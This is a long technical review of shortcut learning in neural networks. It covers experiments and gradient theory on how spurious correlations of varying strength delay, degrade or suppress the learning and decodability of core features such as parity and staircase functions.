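In the second set of experiments, neither feature always predicted the label correctly. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One half of the string contained a linear feature, which a network can compute from a single weighted sum of the digits. The other half contained a parity feature, which depends on whether two particular digits differ. Neither digit alone gives any information about the parity, so a network has to combine them in a hidden layer.

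Hermann and Lampinen trained small five-layer networks on 256 examples with two features, one parity and one linear. They tested the networks' use of each feature on data where the other carried no information about the label. In training, the parity feature always agreed with the label in 90% of examples, while the linear feature's reliability, λ, varied from 50% to 100%. The parity feature plays the core role here as long as the linear feature is less reliable.

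At λ = 0.8, the linear feature is wrong on about 51 of the 256 training examples. The two features disagree on about 67, and parity is right on 46 of those. Since the features err independently, the most accurate rule is to follow parity alone. The networks still relied more on the linear feature. They had enough data to learn parity, because networks trained on the same number of examples relied on it when the linear feature was less reliable.

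The parity feature was also missing from the activations. A linear readout could decode it reliably only from networks whose predictions followed it. A more flexible readout, with a hidden layer of 64 units and 2,048 training examples, did little better. The networks lacked the combination of digits that makes up the parity, but they retained information about individual digits. A readout could recover a single input digit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string that did not help to predict the label.

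Parity did not remain decodable after the networks switched to the linear feature, which counts against the claim that networks generally keep features they do not use. This happened at a correlation far weaker than those in the Dominoes experiments. The linear feature does fit the claim, since it was fairly easy to decode even at λ = 0.5, when it was useless.

The difference probably arises because untrained networks already represent much of the linear feature, whereas parity has to be learned. In one set of runs, a readout from the untrained networks predicted the linear feature with about 75% accuracy and parity no better than chance. Once the linear feature explains most of the labels, there may be too little left to gain from learning another feature.

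We cannot tell from the experiment whether parity disappears gradually or at a threshold. Hermann and Lampinen fitted straight lines to summarise how use and decoded accuracy change with λ, and a straight line has the same slope everywhere. If decoded accuracy were 90% at λ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 50% at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the best-fitting line would fall steadily from 96% to 44%, about 10 points per step, and would not show the jump. Detecting a threshold would require closely spaced values of λ and the results of individual runs, since an average over five runs can look smooth if each run switches at a slightly different λ.

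We also do not know how much the results depend on the small training set, because Hermann and Lampinen did not repeat the experiment with more examples. A network can memorise a few dozen exceptions instead of learning the rule behind them.

### Predictivity and availability

Reliability alone cannot explain why a feature that is right 80% of the time beats one that is right 90% of the time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label, which for the spurious feature is λ. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which they could change one without changing the other:

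1. Pick a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw a spurious value z_s and a core value z_c from bell curves of variance one, centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each value is that feature's guess at the label. The further the centre lies from zero, the more often the guess is right, and a centre of 1.28 makes it right 90% of the time.
3. Multiply each value by a factor, α_s or α_c, and place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. The input is the sum x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c, where w_s and w_c are the directions.

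The centres μ set the predictivity and the factors α set the availability. The factors don't affect predictivity, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Hermann and colleagues could also make a feature less available by passing it through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input.

To measure use, they tested each network on a regular grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. If we code each prediction ŷ as +1 or −1, their measure of reliance on the spurious feature amounts to

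reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|.

A network that follows only the spurious feature has a reliance score of 1, and one that follows only the core feature has a score of −1. Some reliance on the spurious feature can be justified because it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the statistically best classifier's score from the network's score and call the difference the shortcut bias.

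*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) suggests another measure of feature use, the error rate on examples where the two features conflict. It is easier to compute but doesn't correct for the errors that even the best classifier would make.

Hermann and colleagues held the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the spurious feature was equally predictive but more available, their eight-layer networks relied on it more than the best classifier did. With enough amplification of the spurious feature, the networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

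Their theory, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, shows how the two properties trade off. In a linear network, availability doesn't affect which feature has more influence. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the feature with the larger product αμ has more influence, so the spurious feature outweighs the core feature when α_s μ_s is greater than α_c μ_c. For a core feature with predictivity 0.9, the crossover points are as follows.

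| Availability of the spurious feature relative to the core feature | μ_s at the crossover | λ above which the spurious feature has more influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The derivation assumes that examples of each class lie close together and replaces the ReLU formula with an approximation, so these numbers are not predictions for real networks. Still, the critical λ need not be the same across datasets, because in this derivation doubling the availability of the spurious feature moves the crossover from 0.90 to 0.74 even though the core feature is unchanged.

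Experiments on images gave broadly similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. The network was biased towards the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. They also used Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label with 99% reliability. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. At the same λ, enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or turning the background grey each made the networks rely more on the bird.

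Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extended the idea to datasets where nobody can set availability directly. They start from a matrix K, called the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. If g lists the label that a feature assigns to each example, its availability is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

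where ‖K‖ is the overall size of the matrix. The score is high when the feature lines up with the patterns the network learns fastest. In digits with a patch in the corner, the patch scored higher as it grew from one pixel to seven by seven. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, the labels that a network's mistakes suggested it was following scored higher than the true labels.

On this measure, predictivity and availability are no longer independent. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network learns patterns faster when a larger part of the training data shares them, other things being equal. Raising λ enlarges the groups in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, so it should also make that feature more available. An experiment that changes only the mix of groups may therefore change both predictivity and availability.

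The ranking of features also depends on the task. In the Trifeature images, colour ranked above shape, and shape above texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested image classifiers by removing two of these features at a time. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and near zero with only colour. These accuracies measure which features the classifiers use, rather than which they represent, and colour is presumably a poor guide to the identity of the objects people usually photograph.

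### Strong and weak representations

Easy features can dominate a network's activations even when the network also has to compute hard ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave networks a separate output for each feature, so the features did not compete to predict one label. The easy feature was the value of one digit in a string, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The trained networks predicted both features perfectly on new strings.

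Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They used linear regression to predict every activation from the feature's value, then computed the fraction of the total variance that the prediction accounted for. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

Yet both features were perfectly decodable, since the network's final layer was a linear readout that got both right. Methods that pick out the largest patterns in the activations can therefore miss a feature that is faint but fully present. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the easy feature survived intact, but accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions.

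The network used this faint signal to answer about the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the typical activations for strings with and without the hard feature. Adding or subtracting this difference flipped the network's answer about the hard feature and left its answer about the easy one unchanged. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) calls a feature steerable when editing the activations changes what the model does, and treats this as a stronger claim than decodability. A core feature that is present but unused should be decodable but hardly steerable, because the network's predictions do not depend on it.

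Part of the gap between the two features came from the order of learning. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still explained more variance. Features present in 10% of the strings also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks got both right. The ranking again depended on the architecture. In images of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, while convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour more strongly, although both learned colour faster.

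A weakly represented feature is harder to decode when the readout favours strongly represented ones. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the activations of networks that had learned both features, using a label that each feature predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy feature. Fitting the readout to balanced data removes the advantage of using the spurious feature, but it does not solve every decoding problem.

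Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain it with a short calculation. Linear readouts often include a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If s_k is the variance of the activations along direction k, and c_k is how much the readout's output changes per standard deviation along it, the penalty equals

Σ c_k² / s_k.

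Producing the same effect on the output incurs a larger weight penalty along a direction with little variance. If the two features in the parity experiment each lay along one direction, with 50% of the variance for the easy feature and 5% for the hard one, using the hard one would incur ten times the penalty. Even without a penalty, gradient descent tends towards a solution with a similar preference for high-variance directions when the classes can be separated perfectly.

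Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear readout by 13.5 points. That readout was fitted to correlated data, so the gain mostly reflects which features the readout used. But whitening also improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, which fits the readout to balanced data, so some published decoded accuracies for that dataset are probably too low. On the other two datasets, whitening made no statistically significant difference to deep feature reweighting.

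In the Trifeature images, readouts decoded some features less accurately after training than from an untrained network. If training made colour much stronger in the activations, shape could have become harder for a readout to find even if little information about it was lost. Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of readout settings, including some with no weight penalty, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. Repeating the readouts on whitened activations would test it directly.

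A failed readout cannot completely rule out that a network represents a feature. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, where a system computes with data that remain encrypted and so uses information that no simple decoder could find. In the 2020 experiment, however, the networks' predictions also stopped following parity over the same range of λ in which parity became undecodable. The simplest explanation is that these networks had learned little or nothing about parity.

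## Experiments on how long the core feature takes to learn

Hermann and Lampinen's networks had only 256 training examples, so they might have learned parity with more data and training time. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues trained networks on similar strings, generating new examples at every training step. They measured how much longer a network needs to learn the core feature as the spurious correlation gets stronger.

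### Parity and staircase functions

Each input is a string of digits, each +1 or −1. A core function of some of the digits determines the label, a spurious function depends on other digits, and the remaining digits are noise. With probability λ, Qiu and colleagues draw a random string on which the spurious function agrees with the label. Otherwise, they draw a random string on which it disagrees. The degree of a function is the number of digits it depends on.

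The experiments used two kinds of function, parity and staircase. A parity function multiplies its digits together. A staircase function adds up the first digit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three and so on, then outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. With three digits, the sum is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Parity | Staircase sum | Staircase output |
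|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |

Changing the first digit to −1 reverses every output in the table. The first digit alone therefore predicts the staircase function correctly 75% of the time, but it predicts parity only half the time, and knowing the second digit as well doesn't help. A network can learn a staircase one product at a time, improving at each step, but it can't make this kind of partial progress on parity. The computation needed grows exponentially with degree for parity and polynomially for staircases.

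### Learning time at different correlation strengths

The main experiments used a network with 100 hidden neurons and trained it on 10,000 new examples per epoch. Learning time was the number of epochs before the core correlation reached 0.95 (97.5% accuracy). This correlation measures how much the network's predictions rely on the core feature. The core feature becomes decodable earlier, since retraining the last layer improved predictions most early in training.

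The time needed to learn the core feature changed little until the correlation strength λ reached about 0.8, then rose substantially. With parity functions, learning became much slower above λ = 0.9. Even at λ = 0.99, where an epoch contains only about 100 minority examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

Part of the apparent threshold comes from plotting learning time against λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the minority share from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 cuts the share by a factor of 20. But this doesn't explain the whole threshold. If the network needed a fixed number of minority examples, the learning time would have grown 2.5 times by λ = 0.8. It changed much less than that, so the network must have learned the core feature from fewer minority examples.

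Easier spurious features caused longer delays, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning. Parity runs varied a lot when λ and the degree of the spurious function were both high. A few such runs that get stuck for a long time can sharply raise the average. Staircase runs were much more consistent.

### Fixed training sets

When the dataset is limited, slow learning of the core feature leads to poor final accuracy. Qiu and colleagues repeated the parity experiments with fixed sets of 20,000 and 40,000 examples. Many runs with 20,000 examples ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, strong spurious correlations significantly reduced the final use of the core feature, even though the set has 4,000 minority examples at λ = 0.9. Networks trained on 60,000 staircase examples also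 did worse at higher λ.

For two harder tasks, Qiu and colleagues measured the core feature's presence as well as its use. One task has a core staircase of degree 14 and a spurious staircase of degree 10. The other is a version of Dominoes in which the core feature is whether one picture shows a cat or a dog, and the spurious feature is whether the other shows a truck or a car. The table shows the published correlations converted to accuracies on balanced data.

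| Task | λ | Use, trained at λ = 0.5 | Use, trained at this λ | Presence, trained at this λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 0.9 | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Hard Dominoes | 0.95 | 85% | 69% | 78% |

In the staircase task, the correlation lowered accuracy by 10 points, and retraining the last layer recovered only 3 of them. In the Dominoes task, retraining recovered a little over half of the loss. The core feature was therefore degraded in both tasks, assuming it was above the floor, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no loss of presence in Dominoes images at the same λ, but their spurious feature was an easy 0 or 1. A harder spurious feature doesn't guarantee that the core feature survives, particularly when the core feature is harder too.

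### Separate neurons for the two features

Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights between the input digits and the hidden neurons at λ = 0.9 to see where the core feature develops. Some neurons quickly developed large weights on the spurious digits and kept them for the rest of training. The core feature emerged later, in neurons that had not developed these large weights early on. Under simplifying assumptions, a neuron dominated by spurious digits gets no gradient towards the core digits late in training. A small network might therefore have no neurons left to learn the core feature.

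Image networks showed a similar division. Qiu and colleagues fitted one final layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one, then compared the neurons that each layer weighted heavily. On Waterbirds, they found 135 core neurons and 72 spurious ones, with 6 in both groups. On Dominoes, the numbers were 86 and 81, with 5 in both. Removing the shared neurons lowered the decoded core correlation from 0.834 to 0.779 on Waterbirds and hardly changed it on Dominoes.

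This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the strings, because a neuron can carry information about a feature even if the readout gives it little weight. Chew and Wang later found that many channels in a Dominoes network responded about equally to both features. In the strings, each feature has its own digits, so the weights show directly what each neuron responds to.

When the core and spurious features occupy separate neurons, last-layer retraining can reduce the weight on the spurious neurons while still using the core ones. In the parity network, retraining on balanced data lowered the mean final-layer weight of the spurious neurons from 0.97 to 0.01 and that of the core neurons from 1.53 to 0.57. The ratio of core to spurious weight therefore rose from 1.6 to 57. Retraining on the original correlated data raised it only to 3.6.

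During ordinary training with λ at about 0.6, the total weight of the spurious neurons shrank as the network learned the core feature, and the spurious feature became harder to decode. At high λ, the spurious neurons kept their weight and the spurious feature remained easy to decode, even when the loss included a penalty on large weights.

The loss function suggests why. Suppose the core neurons contribute γ_c to the score of the correct label, and the spurious neurons contribute γ_s to the score of whichever label the spurious feature indicates. The average loss is then

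λ · log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − λ) · log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

Before the network learns the core feature, γ_c is zero and the loss is lowest at γ_s = log(λ/(1 − λ)). As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls towards ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), half its starting value. This limit comes from minimising the formula for large γ_c, whereas Qiu and colleagues state that the best γ_s tends to zero.

| λ | Best γ_s before core learning | Best γ_s when γ_c is very large |
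|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

At λ = 0.6, the spurious neurons never contribute much. At λ = 0.99, keeping them can lower the loss even when the network already predicts every label correctly from the core feature, because they make the network more confident on the 99% of examples where the two features agree. A large spurious subnetwork therefore does not imply that the core feature is missing.

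### Does the initial gradient explain the threshold?

Qiu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the sharp rise in learning time. The first is that the spurious feature has a larger gradient than the core feature at the start of training only if λ exceeds a critical value. The second is that neurons that have learned the spurious feature are harder to change when λ is high. We can test the first explanation for parity functions because the paper gives formulas for both gradients.

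The formulas assume that every starting weight is +1 or −1. A hidden neuron then switches on when most of the digits match the signs of its weights, so it acts like a majority vote. Let ξ_k be the correlation between a majority vote of all n digits and the product of any k of them. For a spurious parity of degree s and a core parity of degree c, the initial gradients on their digits, relative to the noise digits, have the sizes

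- spurious: (λ − ½) · |ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1)|
- core: ½ · |ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)|

Setting these equal gives the crossover

λ* = ½ + ½ · |ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)| / |ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1)|.

For odd n and k, the size of ξ_k is proportional to C(m, j)/C(2m, 2j), where m = (n − 1)/2, j = (k − 1)/2, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The signs of ξ₁, ξ₃, ξ₅ and so on alternate, so each difference in the formula adds two sizes together. With 21 digits and a core parity of degree 10, the crossovers are as follows.

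| Degree of the spurious parity | λ at which its initial gradient overtakes the core one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1 |

Several of the parity experiments used degrees 4 and 10 with about 20 digits. For that pair, the spurious gradient is already larger than the core gradient at λ = 0.55, far below the values where learning slowed down. The first explanation gives a crossover near 0.8 only when the spurious parity is almost as complex as the core parity.

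A more basic difficulty is that the core formula doesn't contain λ, so at the start of training the push towards the core digits is the same at λ = 0.5 and at λ = 0.99. The initial gradients can determine which feature the network learns first, but the slowdown in core learning must come from something later in training. One possible cause is that the remaining gradient towards the core feature shrinks by a factor of 4λ(1 − λ) once the network has learned the spurious feature.

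LaBonte and Muthukumar's results independently support a crossover close to 0.5 when the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature. Their core feature is a parity of two digits and their spurious feature is a single digit. They prove that, for long enough inputs, the model learns the spurious feature faster early in training at any fixed λ above 0.5. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a linearised model of training, which at first learns a common and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature.

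The first explanation works better for staircases. The experiments also paired a core staircase of degree 14 with a spurious one of degree 7. The first core digit has a correlation of 0.21 with the label at every λ. The first spurious digit has a correlation of 0.31 × (2λ − 1), which exceeds that of the core digit when λ is above about 0.84. This is near the observed rise, but it shows only which feature has the stronger early signal. The parity formulas are also approximate guides at best, because the networks in the experiments started from small random weights instead of weights of ±1.

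### A simpler task with no flat region

Learning time does not always rise sharply at high λ. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) measured learning times on a task that a single layer can solve. Each input has a core part, which takes one of d values, and a spurious part, which takes one of two. Odd core values have one label and even core values have the other. The spurious part agrees with the label unless the core value lies in a middle band, where the spurious part is random. A narrower band means a stronger correlation.

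Chiang trained linear networks of one, two and three layers on fresh examples and counted the training steps until each network classified every possible input correctly. The figures are averages over 25 runs, and Chiang's flip rates of 0.5, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 are converted to λ.

| λ | One layer, d = 50 | Three layers, d = 50 | One layer, d = 500 | Three layers, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 306 | 106 | 576 | 367 |
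| 0.75 | 1,420 | 179 | 4,321 | 399 |
| 0.90 | 2,664 | 242 | 7,912 | 550 |
| 0.96 | 3,680 | 302 | 11,127 | 792 |

With one layer and d = 50, learning took more than four times as long at λ = 0.75 as with no correlation, so there was no flat region. Raising λ from 0.75 to 0.90 cut the minority share by a factor of 2.5 and added 1,244 training steps. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.96 cut the share by the same factor and added 1,016. With three layers, the same two increases in λ added 63 and 60 training steps. Learning time is therefore roughly linear in the logarithm of the minority share, at least over this range.

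The three-layer network with d = 500 behaved more like Qiu and colleagues' networks. Its learning time rose by only 9% between λ = 0.5 and 0.75, then by 38% and 44% over the next two increases in λ. So whether the curve starts flat seems to depend on the network and the input, even when the task follows the same simple rule.

These networks plateaued for a while at an accuracy of λ, which is what the spurious part alone gives. The weights on the spurious part grew first, and a network could classify everything correctly only after the weights on the middle band overtook them. Chiang also found that the spurious weights remained large after the network had learned the task, much like the spurious neurons in the string experiments.

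The growing strength of the spurious weights probably causes the delay. Each core value in the band comes with the wrong spurious part half the time, whatever the band's width, so strengthening the correlation reduces the number of core values that have minority examples without making any particular minority example rarer. A network at λ = 0.96 has fewer exceptions to learn than one at λ = 0.75 and encounters each one just as often in training, but still takes longer.

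### Learning rate and optimiser

Training settings can matter as much as the strength of the correlation. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 parity strings at λ = 0.9 until the networks fitted the training set. Accuracy on balanced test strings measures how much a network uses the core feature, and a network that followed only the spurious feature would score 50%. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 86% across learning rates between 0.01 and 0.75, and higher rates did better.

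Barsbey and colleagues attribute this benefit to confident mistakes on minority examples, which arise because a high learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly. Once the network has learned the spurious feature, its loss on majority examples nearly vanishes, while its loss on minority examples keeps growing. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the network always scores the label indicated by the spurious feature 1 point higher than the other label. Minority examples then account for 32% of the total loss. If the gap grows to 3 points, they account for 87%, although they are only a tenth of the data. The minority examples then dominate the next updates, which weaken the spurious neurons.

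In image experiments, the peak share of the training loss that came from minority examples correlated strongly with final accuracy on balanced data, as this explanation predicts. Batch size and momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into the next, had effects similar to that of the learning rate. On coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% across learning rates, from 68% to 90% across batch sizes, and from 68% to 91% across momentum values.

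The choice between Adam and SGD matters for strings as well as for the vehicle images. *The Rich and the Simple* used staircase strings at λ = 0.9, with a core function of degree 8 and a single spurious digit. At a comparable training loss, decoded accuracy was 93.5% with Adam and 75.5% with SGD. The SGD network's ordinary test accuracy was 89.6%, about what the spurious digit alone would give.

### When longer training helps

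Longer training helps most clearly when it brings new minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 5,000 fresh examples at each step. At λ = 0.9, the spurious feature grew rapidly and the core feature remained suppressed during the run they show in detail. When the correlation was weak enough, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the core feature at around step 500. More neurons learned it when the correlation was weaker.

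Repeated passes over a fixed training set may add much less. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on coloured digits until it classified every training image correctly, then continued until the training loss fell below 0.00001. The extra training barely changed accuracy on balanced test images, at either low or high learning rates. The network had already fitted its minority images, perhaps by memorising some of them, so little loss remained to push it towards learning the shapes of the digits.

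## Theory of the learning signal that remains

A network that has learned the spurious feature still makes errors, and it can learn the core feature only from the gradient of those errors. For networks trained with the logistic loss, we can calculate the size of that gradient at each λ. The gradient shrinks smoothly as the correlation strengthens, but experiments with a fixed training length can still show a sudden loss of the core feature.

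Some theories of spurious correlation treat the core and spurious features as fixed inputs and calculate how much weight a classifier gives each, so they explain how the classifier uses the features. Other theories model a network that has to learn the core feature in its hidden layer, and only these directly address whether that feature ends up degraded or absent.

### From the spurious score to the core gradient

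Qiu and colleagues derive the factor 4λ(1 − λ) for a network that has to learn the core feature. If one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and adds a score γ to the label that feature indicates, while the rest still outputs roughly zero, the network gives that label the probability φ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

1. Set γ to log(λ/(1 − λ)), its best value before the network learns the core feature. The probability φ(γ) is then exactly λ. At λ = 0.99 the network is 99% confident in the background's answer, and the background is right 99% of the time.
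2. Find the error that remains on each example. With the logistic loss, an example's weight in the gradient is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. That is 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority example.
3. Add up the gradient towards the core feature. Take a hidden unit u(x) that responds only to the core digits, and let E be the average of y·u(x), where y is the label. Majority examples contribute λ · (1 − λ) · E and minority examples contribute (1 − λ) · λ · E, so the total is 2λ(1 − λ)E.
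4. Compare this with λ = 0.5. There the best γ is zero, every example has an error of ½, and the total is ½E. The ratio is 4λ(1 − λ).

Step 3 uses the same E for both groups. This assumption is valid when the core and spurious features occupy separate digits and are related only through the label, as in the string experiments, but it may fail in photographs, for example if ducks in forests are also smaller or darker than ducks on water.

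Minority examples supply half of the core gradient at every λ, however few there are, because each has a much larger error. At λ = 0.99, one minority example contributes as much to this gradient as 99 majority examples.

The gradient recovers somewhat as the network learns, because the best spurious score falls towards half its starting value. As the core score grows, the ratio approaches 2√(λ(1 − λ)), the square root of the starting factor. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the ratio numerically and found that the slowdown is milder late in training.

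| λ | 4λ(1 − λ) | Slowdown when core learning starts | Slowdown when the core score is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.0040 | 250 | 16 |

For small minority shares, the starting slowdown is close to 1/(4(1 − λ)), so it grows tenfold whenever the share shrinks tenfold. The gradient does not collapse at any particular value of λ. The slowdown is small at λ = 0.8 and large at λ = 0.99, which fits the learning times of the string networks, which were nearly flat at first as λ increased and then rose steeply.

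The factor 4λ(1 − λ) also describes how much data the network needs. The gradient from a single example is mostly noise, and its variance shrinks by the same factor as the signal. Because the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the squared signal divided by the variance, it shrinks by this factor too. At λ = 0.99, the network therefore has to average over 25 times as many examples as at λ = 0.5 to detect the core feature equally well. Training for 25 times as many steps provides enough data if the examples are fresh, but not if the extra steps repeat a small training set.

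These slowdowns apply when the network learns the spurious feature completely before it starts on the core feature. If it learns the two together, as with staircase functions, some core learning happens while the gradient is still strong. The gradient weakens earlier when the spurious feature is simpler, and Qiu and colleagues use this to explain why simpler spurious features cause longer delays.

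We can also drop the assumption that γ is at its best value. For any γ, the core gradient is E times

λ − (2λ − 1)φ(γ).

The core feature's remaining learning signal falls from ½ at γ = 0 to 1 − λ when γ is very large. At the best γ it is 2λ(1 − λ), so when the correlation is imperfect (λ < 1), an overconfident spurious part can reduce the signal by at most another factor of two. At λ = 1, the lower limit is zero.

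### How a fixed training length produces a cutoff

Suppose a network needs T₀ steps to learn the core feature without a correlation, and we always stop after T steps. If the starting slowdown applies throughout, the network learns the feature in time only when 4λ(1 − λ) is at least T₀/T. The cutoff is therefore at

λ = ½(1 + √(1 − T₀/T)).

With T₀ = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the cutoff is λ = 0.974. Doubling training to 20,000 steps raises the cutoff to 0.987, which halves the minority share at the cutoff from 2.6% to 1.3%.

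How sharp the cutoff looks depends on how the feature grows. The next table compares two cases for a core detector whose size starts at 0.001 and would reach 1 after 1,000 steps if there were no spurious correlation. In one case it grows by a fixed amount per step, and in the other by a fixed percentage.

| λ | Steps needed | Size after 10,000 steps, fixed amount | Size after 10,000 steps, fixed percentage |
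|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5,263 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 8,591 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 12,755 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 25,253 | 0.40 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 250,250 | 0.04 | 0.0013 |

With percentage growth, the detector goes from fully formed to almost absent between λ = 0.97 and 0.99, while the minority share shrinks only threefold. This drop would look like a threshold even on a logarithmic axis, although the gradient changes smoothly. Percentage growth is the more realistic case for a network with a hidden layer, because the gradient on each layer's weights is proportional to the other layer's weights, so growth in one layer speeds up growth in the other. A sharp drop in decoded accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a true threshold unless it stays at the same λ after longer training.

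As λ rises, the model stops using the core feature before the feature stops being decodable, so at the end of a fixed run there should be a range of λ in which the core feature is decodable but unused. The model classifies a minority example correctly only when the core score exceeds the spurious score. If the spurious part keeps adjusting to its best value, this happens at a core score of 1.4 when λ = 0.9 and 2.6 when λ = 0.99. A readout fitted to balanced data can detect a core score well below these values because it can reduce the weight on the spurious part.

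### Perfect correlation

At λ = 1, the formula log(λ/(1 − λ)) gives an infinite score, which no network reaches in a finite number of steps. The spurious score keeps growing and the errors keep shrinking. The gradient towards the core feature shrinks with the errors but does not reach zero.

In the simplest case, a single weight on the spurious feature follows the gradient, and time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The score γ then obeys dγ/dt = 1/(1 + e^γ), which gives γ + e^γ = t + 1. The core gradient is 2/(1 + e^γ) times its value without a correlation, or roughly 2/t times.

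| Time | Spurious score | Core gradient compared with λ = 0.5 | Core gradient added up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.021 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0020 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0002 | 9.2 |

The last column is in units of E. A network trained without the correlation (λ = 0.5) receives ½ per unit of time until it learns the core feature, so it would collect 9.2, the total for ten thousand units of training at λ = 1, in about 18 units. Almost a quarter of the total at λ = 1 comes from the first ten units.

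At perfect correlation, networks therefore learn core features mostly near the start of training, before the spurious score grows large. A feature that needs little gradient can be learned in that time, but one that needs a lot will probably not be fully learned. This would explain why the Dominoes networks learned to tell a 7 from a 9 at λ = 1 but learned nothing measurable about cars and trucks. A core feature can also be partly learned at λ = 1, in which case longer training should improve it very slowly.

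The gradient always points towards the core feature, however weakly, so the calculation doesn't predict that training will erase the feature. But Hermann and Lampinen found some features harder to decode after training at perfect correlation than before it. Something else must cause that, such as the spurious feature taking over neurons that carried some core information, or a penalty on large weights that outweighs the weak gradient towards the core feature.

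In this model, runs at λ = 0.999 and λ = 1 should also be nearly the same for the first hundred units of time. The core gradient at λ = 1 takes about 500 units to fall to the level where it would settle at λ = 0.999. A short experiment would therefore show no break at λ = 1, even if a very long one would.

### An exact analysis of a network that builds the core feature

These calculations assume that the spurious and core parts of the network are already separate. LaBonte and Muthukumar drop that assumption and analyze a two-layer ReLU network from its random starting weights, with both layers training together on fresh examples. Their theorem applies directly to representation because it describes how strongly each hidden neuron responds to the two core digits and to the single spurious one.

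The proof divides training into stages. In a very short opening stage, each neuron's weight on the spurious digit takes the sign that makes it useful, and then it grows exponentially. The core weights grow at a comparable percentage rate, but the steady push that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the length of the input (about 100 times smaller for 10,000 digits). By the end of this growth stage, the network predicts entirely from the spurious digit.

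The final stage takes up most of training. The spurious score is now large enough that the bound on core growth contains the factor e^(−γ), where γ is the average spurious score. Besides having a head start, the spurious feature now suppresses the core feature as it grows. The core weights end at no more than a modest multiple of their random starting values, so accuracy on minority examples tends to zero.

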